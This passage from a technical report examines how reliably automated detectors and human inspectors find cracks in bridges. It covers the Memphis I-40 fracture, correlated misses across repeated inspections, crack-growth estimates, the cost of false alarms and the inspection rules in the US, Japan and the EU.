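The software and the inspector won't miss cracks independently, because a crack that is faint in a photograph is hard for both to see. An inspector who searches carefully may therefore still find few of the cracks the software left unmarked. To distinguish this from careless searching, an experiment would need to show the same unmarked cracks to different inspectors, with the software marking other parts of the image for some inspectors and switched off for the rest. Eye-tracking glasses like those in the Tokyo footbridge study could show whether inspectors still looked at the unmarked areas.

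There is some evidence on how well people assess defects from photographs without software. In *Viability of bridge inspectors determining defect ratings using photographic images*, Nepomuceno, Vardanega and colleagues (2023) gave ten people, most with inspection experience, photographs from routine inspections of ten British bridges, one bridge each. The participants recorded 206 defects of all kinds, compared with 196 recorded by the inspectors on site, and tended to rate defects as more severe than the inspectors did.

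The two groups reported similar totals but may not have found the same defects, and nobody independently established which defects were real. The on-site inspectors also chose what to photograph, so a crack they walked past was less likely to reach the reviewers. With photographs from a drone on a fixed path, reviewers would lose the benefit of the inspectors' selection and would have to look through far more sound concrete than they did in this study's 50 to 145 photographs per bridge.

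### The I-40 bridge at Memphis

An inspection failure in the United States shows that an image of a crack is not enough. On 11 May 2021, inspectors found a partial fracture in the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries six lanes of Interstate 40 over the Mississippi River at Memphis. The fracture was at a welded joint between plates in a tie, a box-shaped beam in tension that holds the ends of an arch together, according to the official engineering study, WJE's *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021). The authorities closed the bridge the same day. Tudor (2022), director of the Arkansas Department of Transportation, gives the reopening date as 2 August and the cost as $10 million in the presentation *National Roadshow Series*.

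Three days after the closure, the department confirmed that a drone video from May 2019 showed damage in the same place, according to the State of Arkansas' *ARDOT Confirms Earlier Evidence of Damage on I-40 Bridge*. The engineering firm Michael Baker International had taken the video, according to *Beam Fracture on Closed Mississippi River Bridge* in the construction trade magazine ENR. The Drive's *Obvious Crack Visible In Closed I-40 Bridge as Far Back as 2016* reports that an amateur photographer later found the crack in pictures from a kayaking trip in August 2016, when it already extended more than halfway up the beam.

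This crack was over 300 mm long, more than twice the length of the longest crack in the Purdue trial. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* gives the beam's dimensions as 24 by 32 inches, and the crack ran more than halfway up the beam, so it exceeded 300 mm even if the height was the smaller dimension.

Inspectors nevertheless missed the fracture repeatedly. According to the department's report, as described in Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, one inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. The department dismissed him and rejected his explanation that safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from spotting the fracture. The FHWA reviewed the state's inspection programme and made 18 recommendations, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam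 Crack to Fabrication*.

These misses are unlikely to be due to chance. Inspectors at Purdue missed about 10% of the longest cracks. If each inspection after the kayaker's photograph had an independent 10% chance of missing this crack, the chance that the 2017, 2019 and 2020 inspections would all miss it was 1 in 1,000. Whether the cause was the inspector's work or his access to the beam, it was the same each year, so repeating the inspection did little to reduce the risk. A detector could also repeat its misses if it examined the same beam every year from the same distance with the same settings.

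A detector might have caught the crack in the 2019 video. The Eindhoven formula gives a 300 mm crack a 70% chance of detection at 0.5 pixels per millimetre, but it comes from still photographs that inspectors had taken of cracks they already knew about. A video of a large bridge also contains many joints, shadows and stains, so the alarm could have been one of hundreds, and someone would still have had to look at it and order a closer inspection.

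Whether a detector would have helped also depends on how people used the video in 2019. If nobody examined that stretch of the beam, a detector could have drawn attention to it. If someone did examine it and took the crack for a stain or a shadow, that person might also have dismissed the detector's alarm. The crack looks obvious in the pictures now that viewers know where it is.

The case does show the value of keeping images. Stored video can be checked later for defects the inspector overlooked, which isn't possible with a report that only says a beam has none. An owner could also run a new detector over old footage at little cost compared with another inspection.

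A miss by a detector in service would be hard to trace for the same reason. Someone would have to find the crack later by other means, show that it was already there during the automated inspection, and check what the software reported. The scan comparison at London Bridge Station missed a 5 mm crack, and this is known only because workers had already found and filled it. A hairline crack that grows for several years before anyone finds it may look like a new one. A lack of reported misses would therefore be weak evidence that a detector had missed few cracks, unless the owner had kept the original images and the detector's output and had reinspected some of the surfaces by hand.

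## What missed small cracks mean for inspection plans and rules

A missed crack does no harm if someone finds it before it becomes dangerous. Owners already rely on this with human inspectors, who miss about half of the shortest fatigue cracks. It is also the best argument for accepting a detector that misses small cracks, but the argument holds only if the cracks grow slowly and later inspections have a real chance of finding them.

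### How fast a missed crack grows

Engineers usually model fatigue cracks with the Paris–Erdogan law, which *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) applies to bridges:

da/dN = C (ΔK)^m, with ΔK = G · Δσ · √(πa).

Here a is the crack size and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the crack growth per cycle. The constants C and m come from fatigue tests on the steel. ΔK describes how strongly each load cycle stresses the crack tip. It depends on the stress range Δσ, the crack size and a correction G for the shape of the part.

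With m = 3, a common value for steel, the growth rate is proportional to a^1.5. A 100 mm crack then grows about 32 times as fast as a 10 mm crack under the same traffic. The time a crack takes to grow from size a₁ to size a₂ is proportional to

1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂.

Suppose a crack at a weld takes two years to grow from 10 to 25 mm, and the member breaks when the crack reaches its critical size of 300 mm.

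| Growth | Time |
|---|---|
| 10 to 25 mm | 24 months |
| 25 to 100 mm | 21 months |
| 100 to 300 mm | 9 months |

Inspections about two years apart could take place when this crack measures roughly 10, 25 and 100 mm. After the third inspection, less than a year is left.

The critical crack size is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. On the Memphis bridge, WJE found that when the temperature fell by 20°F (11°C), the tension in the tie that had fractured rose by about 710 kN, or 3.5% of the design tension from the bridge's own weight. A 3.5% rise in stress would shorten the critical length by about 7%.

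The argument from slow growth also does not apply to the Memphis fracture, because WJE found no sign of fatigue growth in it. Two cracks, 171 and 203 mm long, had formed in and around the weld through hydrogen cracking, which can occur during welding. A few millimetres of steel hid them from the outside. They then spread in three sudden fractures. The second broke through the outer surface, and by then the crack crossed all but 165 mm of the plate's height, so no camera outside the beam could have recorded it at 10, 25 or 100 mm.

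In reinforced concrete, the main concern is usually corrosion, which tends to leave owners more time to act than a fatigue crack does. But an owner can't do the same calculation for a missed 0.2 mm crack, because the Paris–Erdogan law doesn't describe corrosion and curves showing the probability of detection at each crack width are lacking.

### Three inspections may not give three chances

On the 2026 Eindhoven curve, the detector finds a crack with a probability of 0.52 at 10 mm, 0.71 at 25 mm and 0.89 at 100 mm. If the three inspections are independent, the probability that it misses the crack every time is

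0.479 × 0.295 × 0.113 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

Misses of the same crack in successive inspections are unlikely to be independent. A trained network whose software doesn't change gives the same output for the same photograph. If a drone returns to the same spot with the same camera, only the light, the dirt, small differences in position and the growth of the crack can change the result. A crack that is hidden behind a bracket, or that the network misclassifies as a paint line, may go undetected for years.

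Shook, Millwater and colleagues (2008), in *Simulation of Recurring Automated Inspections on Probability-of-Fracture Estimates*, studied sensors that repeatedly check a titanium disk in an aircraft engine. They argue that later inspections should be modelled as dependent on the first, because the sensor and the way it collects data stay largely the same. Assuming the inspections were independent substantially overstated how well the sensors worked.

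In the extreme case, the same cracks are always the hard ones, and any crack the detector misses at 100 mm is one it also missed at 10 and 25 mm. The probability of three misses is then the probability of a miss at 100 mm, which is 11%, or seven times the first answer. In a case in between, if the difficulty of cracks follows a bell curve and half of its variance carries over from one inspection to the next, the probability is about 6%.

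Dependence between inspections also limits what an owner gains by inspecting more often. Ten independent inspections, each with at least a 52% chance of success, would all miss the crack less than once in 1,000 cases. With complete dependence, only the last inspection before the fracture counts. Even a camera that photographed the weld every day would still have missed about 5% of cracks by the time they reached 300 mm, which is the curve's miss rate at that length. Shook and colleagues likewise concluded that, for their sensors, the probability of detecting a crack of critical size matters most and the rest of the curve matters little.

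An owner can make inspections less alike by changing the camera angle, flying in another season or using a second network trained on other photographs. Alternating the detector with hands-on inspection should help more, since a person can wipe off dirt and look behind a bracket. Neither approach helps much with a crack that is hard for everyone to detect, because changing the viewer doesn't remove the differences between cracks. In the X-ray test by Xia and colleagues, differences between cracks of the same depth accounted for about 91% of the variance.

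Human inspectors can also miss the same crack repeatedly. In *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied repeated tests of a titanium plate with simulated cracks, using an electrical method called eddy-current testing. They warn that an inspector's earlier results can influence later ones, but they still recommend repeating inspections as long as the calculation accounts for the correlation between results.

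The Arkansas transportation department had a procedure for rotating its inspection teams, which should have reduced this risk at Memphis. But according to a report quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, only the lead inspector on record changed, while the inspector the department later dismissed kept examining the same arch spans. In 2018, a different inspector examined that part of the bridge for the first time and also missed the crack, The Independent reported. Changing inspectors therefore doesn't guarantee that a missed crack will be found.

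### What visual inspection adds to the safety of a steel bridge

In *Added value of regular in-service visual inspection to the fatigue reliability*, Hashemi, Maljaars and Snijder estimated how much safer visual inspection makes steel bridges. They assumed a 100-year design life, a visual inspection every 5 to 10 years and a fatigue crack that starts at some point. Their estimate required the probability that an inspector sees the crack before the bridge collapses.

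Hashemi and colleagues estimated in two ways how often fatigue damage is found before a bridge collapses. One estimate uses a published collection of metal bridge failures, in which fatigue caused damage without a collapse in 49 cases and a collapse in 11, so about 81% were found in time. Hashemi and colleagues note that collapses nearly always get reported while cracks found in time often don't, which would make the true figure higher. But inspectors may have found some of the 49 with better methods than the naked eye, which would make the figure for the naked eye lower.

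They also asked 24 European fatigue experts. One expert put the probability below 20%, nine chose 20–50%, nine chose 50–80% and five chose more than 80%. Hashemi and colleagues combined these votes into a single figure of 62%. Their method oddly counts a vote for "less than 20%" as 44% and a vote for "more than 80%" as 100%. Taking the middle of each range instead gives 57%, so the flaw changes the answer only slightly.

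The next step is to divide the failure probability that the design code allows without inspection by the probability that inspectors miss the crack:

allowed with inspection = allowed without inspection / (1 − probability of finding the crack in time).

The European code allows a fatigue failure probability of about 1 in 117,000 over 50 years for a critical detail that nobody inspects. If inspections find 81% of cracks in time, a probability of about 1 in 22,000 gives the same safety against collapse. Hashemi and colleagues applied this to a welded cover plate on a 20 m railway girder, using a year of measured Dutch rail traffic. The girder's permitted life was 72 years without inspection, 82 years with inspection using the experts' figure, and 91 years using the figure from the failure records. The owner can keep using the girder for longer because someone will probably see a crack in time,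 although the steel itself doesn't last any longer.

Maljaars, Leonetti and colleagues later combined both kinds of evidence and arrived at 78% (*Systematic derivation of safety factors for the fatigue design of steel bridges*, 2022). This let them lower the design safety factor by about 10%, for example from 1.5 to 1.35 where a failure would have severe consequences.

They used failure records and opinions because the more obvious calculation, which combines a PoD curve with a model of crack growth, gave visual inspection almost no value. They attribute this to the low probability of detection and to pessimistic assumptions about how fast large cracks grow and when they become critical. *Probabilistic fatigue life updating accounting for inspections of multiple critical locations* reports a similar problem for bridge decks and ship hulls, which can have thousands of similar details. The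 result of a visual inspection usually changes their calculated reliability very little.

Maljaars and colleagues also cite a collection of bridge cracks that were often more than 100 mm long when someone first saw them. Much of the safety of visual inspection therefore seems to depend on bridges surviving with long cracks until someone notices them. A detector that replaces inspectors must above all match them on long cracks. The Eindhoven detector does better than the Purdue inspectors on short cracks but may do worse on those longer than 150 mm, so the extra cracks it finds early might not make up for missing a few long ones.

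Hashemi and colleagues' formula also shows why dependence matters. A designer who assumed a 1.6% chance of missing a crack when the true figure was 11% would allow a fatigue failure probability seven times too high.

### The cost of a low decision threshold

Kompanets and colleagues set their threshold very low because a missed crack can endanger a bridge, while people can "easily" remove false alarms. They did not test whether removing false alarms is easy, and that assumption looks weaker in a survey where cracks are rare.

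Suppose a drone takes 10,000 photographs and 20 of them show a crack. The detector flags 90% of these 20, which is 18. It also raises a false alarm on 20% of the 9,980 photographs without a crack, which adds 1,996. Someone has to check 2,014 photographs to find 18 cracks, or about 112 for each crack.

At 30 seconds per photograph, checking the 2,014 that the detector flagged takes about 17 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. But nobody opens the other 7,986, which include the two photographs with missed cracks.

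Checking the alarms takes skill, because deciding that a dark line is only a scratch is an inspection decision. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* (non-destructive examination) leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people, even where AI tools support them. The inspector also won't be able to settle every alarm by looking at a screen. If 5% of the false alarms remain doubtful, someone has to go back to about 100 places on the bridge.

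No trial seems to have measured how accurately bridge inspectors review a list like this. An inspector who has just rejected 200 shadows may pay less attention and expect the next dark line to be a shadow too. If the inspector wrongly dismisses three in ten of the real cracks on the list, the share of cracks found by the whole system falls from 90% to 63%, slightly below the average at Purdue. The detector's PoD curve wouldn't show this loss.

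The owner could shorten the list by using the low threshold only where fatigue cracks are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the photographs show welds of a type known to crack, and these contain 15 of the 20 cracks. At the low threshold, the detector would find about 14 of them and raise 197 false alarms, so about one alarm in 16 would be real. The owner could then set a higher threshold for the other 9,000 photographs and accept more misses there.

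Another option is to save the alarms an inspector has dismissed and hide them in the next survey. This could remove most of the repeated work, but a real crack dismissed by mistake would stay hidden. A safer version would show the alarm again whenever the line has become longer or darker.

The owner can also measure the inspector's attention by adding, say, 50 photographs of known cracks to the list. If the inspector dismisses 15 of them, the inspector is probably dismissing at least 30% of the other cracks on the list too.

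ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from a European network on inspection of nuclear plants, suggests tracking the false-alarm rate as an early warning that a detector is performing poorly. A detector can raise false alarms in any photograph but can miss a crack only where there is one, so when the photographs differ from the training images, the trouble should show up first as extra false alarms. This is sensible, but blurred photographs contain fewer sharp dark lines, so false alarms and true detections might fall together. An owner should therefore look into an unusually low rate as well as a high one.

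### Four uses and the evidence each needs

How much a missed crack matters depends on who else looks for it.

| Use | What happens to a crack the detector misses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before a visit | The inspector can still find it on site | False-alarm rate on sound surfaces; a trial of inspectors with and without the software's marks |
| Second reader | Someone has already looked at the same image | Number of real cracks it adds, and the hours spent checking its alarms |
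| Record of change | Nobody measures its growth | Repeated measurements of cracks that haven't changed |
| Replacement for the inspector | It stays unknown until the next inspection | A blind trial of the whole system and of inspectors on the same cracks, with long cracks included |

Using the software as a second reader carries the least risk. A person examines every photograph and records the cracks before the software shows its results. ENIQ considered exempting this use from a formal test of the software, since the human analysis still takes place, but decided against it. In practice, people may see or anticipate the software's results and search differently as a result. If inspectors see the software's marks first, the software is no longer an independent check.

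Screening is safe only if the inspector still searches the unmarked areas, and the small trials of assisted inspectors did not establish that inspectors do. If the owner uses screening to decide which parts of the bridge to visit, the detector is the only check on the parts nobody visits, so it needs the same evidence as a detector that replaces the inspector. ENIQ makes a similar distinction for people who analyse only the areas that software has flagged.

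For tracking crack growth, consistent measurement matters more than finding every crack. If a length measurement has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of s√2, so growth must exceed about 2.8s to be detectable at the usual 95% level. The Purdue inspectors' length errors had a standard deviation of 32 mm, so two of their measurements could reliably show only growth of more than about 90 mm. A fixed camera should do much better, and an owner can measure how much better by photographing the same unchanged cracks on ten different days. After a software update, someone also has to run the old photographs through the new version, or the update itself may look like growth.

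Replacing inspectors requires the most evidence, because the inspection then depends entirely on the drone, the camera, the software and the person who checks the alarms. The test must also cover inspectors' other work, such as noticing a bent member or cleaning a suspicious weld. Krasnok, a sensor researcher, argues in *Quantum sensors could spot hidden damage in the thousands of US bridges* (2026) that sensors can help engineers decide where to look but cannot replace inspectors. No published test of a crack detector meets the standard in the last row of the table.

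### Stating the smallest crack

A claim that a detector finds "over 90% of cracks" is too vague for an owner to plan inspections around. A usable claim would be that it finds at least 90% of cracks 0.3 mm or wider, with 95% confidence, on dry concrete photographed at 0.1 mm per pixel or finer, with false alarms on no more than 5% of photographs of sound concrete. Anything outside those conditions counts as not inspected.

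ENIQ's guidance describes how to test such a claim. The developer first freezes the software so it can't learn further. An independent body then runs a blind trial with flaws the developer has never seen. To pass, the system may have to find every flaw at or above the stated size. The trial can also include smaller flaws to show how much margin the system has, though it doesn't have to find them. The trial should contain difficult cases, including types of flaw that were rare in the training data.

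The trial also needs enough different flaws, since a detector that finds 10 out of 10 could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Photographing the same 10 cracks on 30 different days doesn't make up for having so few. Xia and colleagues point out that four inspectors examining the same 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector examining 400 different flaws.

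The stated size also affects the inspection interval. After each inspection, the owner has to assume that a crack just below that size remains. In the growth example, a 25 mm crack takes 29 months to reach the critical 300 mm, so an inspection every two years would catch it. A 100 mm crack takes only nine months. The Eindhoven detector finds 90% of cracks at 117 mm, which leaves about seven months, and the Purdue inspectors reach 90% at 140 mm, which leaves five to six months. By this strict test, neither justifies a two-year interval for this crack. Maljaars and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to calculate the value of visual inspection from crack growth.

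A claim about crack size holds only if the photographs are good enough. Before the crew leaves the site, the software should calculate the resolution of every photograph, measure its blur and check that the photographs cover the whole surface. The South Korean drone crew checked coverage and blur. If a photograph fails, the report should list that area as not inspected. Otherwise, many systems would return an empty mask for a blurred photograph, just as they would for a surface with no cracks.

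Planted test cracks check the whole process at once. Before a survey, the owner could fix small steel plates or concrete blocks with measured cracks to the structure, in places unknown to the pilot and whoever checks the alarms. If the survey finds only 18 of 29, something went wrong that day in the flight, the camera, the software or the checking, and the owner has a clear reason to repeat the survey. The owner has to keep photographs of these cracks out of the training data and move the plates and blocks between surveys. The plates may also be cleaner and easier to photograph than an old weld, so a good result shows only that the system was working.

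After each software update, the old test may no longer apply. ENIQ describes a possible arrangement in which the tested version stays in use while a copy learns from new inspections. The copy's results don't count until it passes its own test.

### The rules in December 2026

#### United States

Federal rules cover bridges on all public roads. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* page lists a May 2022 revision and a September 2022 technical correction. The revision, published in the Federal Register (2022), introduced the term "nonredundant steel tension member" for what engineers used to call a fracture-critical member.

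Nonredundant steel tension members need a hands-on inspection, and current federal regulations (eCFR) require the first within 12 months of the bridge opening to traffic. In Texas, TxDOT's *Nonredundant Steel Tension Member Inspections* gives a typical interval of 24 months and allows inspectors to add dye, magnetic-particle or ultrasonic tests.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2024) require arm's-length access for a hands-on inspection, so on a plain reading photographs from a drone 3 m away don't qualify, however good the software is. The rule limits the inspector's distance but doesn't set how many cracks the inspector must find. An owner can still use a detector to prepare for the visit, check the inspector's findings, or keep a record.

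For many bridges, the maximum interval between routine inspections is 24 months. Roads & Bridges' *Bridge Safety in Five Steps* explains that some bridges qualify for 48 months, and that a more rigorous risk assessment can extend some intervals to 72 months. If an owner used a clean result from a detector to justify a 72-month interval, a missed crack could break the member well before the next inspection. In the growth example, a missed 10 mm crack reaches 300 mm after 53 months.

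#### Japan

Japan's rules leave more room for alternatives. According to NILIM, the national research institute for land and infrastructure, ministerial orders that took effect in July 2014 require a close visual inspection every five years of every component in about 700,000 road bridges and 10,000 tunnels. NILIM's English text of the guideline also accepts "other methods that can provide an equivalent evaluation to a close visual inspection".

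Because the wording requires an equivalent evaluation and doesn't mention an equal number of cracks, a detector that misses hairline cracks could qualify if the misses don't change the assessment of the bridge. That makes sense for ordinary reinforced concrete, but much less for a prestressed beam, where a narrow crack can change the assessment. People also remain responsible. According to the Japan Bridge Engineering Center, road administrators decide which of four condition categories a bridge belongs to. The center describes inspection technology as a response to labour shortages.

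The centre also helps the government compile catalogues of how such technologies perform, which owners can use to compare equipment. A catalogue is more useful than a single accuracy figure if it gives the test conditions and the size of the cracks. Owners still have to judge whether a listed system suits a particular bridge.

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't yet impose its high-risk obligations on crack detectors. Most of the Act's provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, an amendment postponed the high-risk obligations so that technical standards could be ready first. Stand-alone systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that are safety components of products covered by other EU safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028,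 according to the law firm DLA Piper.

It is unclear whether a crack detector will count as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the Act is aimed at AI used as a safety component, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment narrowed the definition of that term. Software that only suggests places for an inspector to check is probably less likely to meet the definition than software whose output alone determines whether a bridge stays open. An owner buying a system that will still be in use in 2028 should ask the supplier to state in writing which category it expects the system to fall into.

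#### Guidance on testing

The most detailed guidance on qualifying machine learning for inspection still comes from the nuclear industry. ENIQ wrote its 2021 document for nuclear plants, but the principles also apply elsewhere. The 2026 edition of ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* now lists that document as a recommended practice, and a 2025 ENIQ position paper adapts the general method to non-nuclear uses.

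A guide from the standards organisation ASTM (2021) covers software that helps people recognise defects. It applies only to systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification, so it excludes detectors that keep learning in service. Like Kompanets and colleagues, it treats a false alarm as less serious than a miss, but it also calls for users to minimise false alarms.

None of these documents sets a crack width or length that a detector must find on a bridge. An owner who wants a required crack size, a blind trial and planted cracks will have to write them into the contract.
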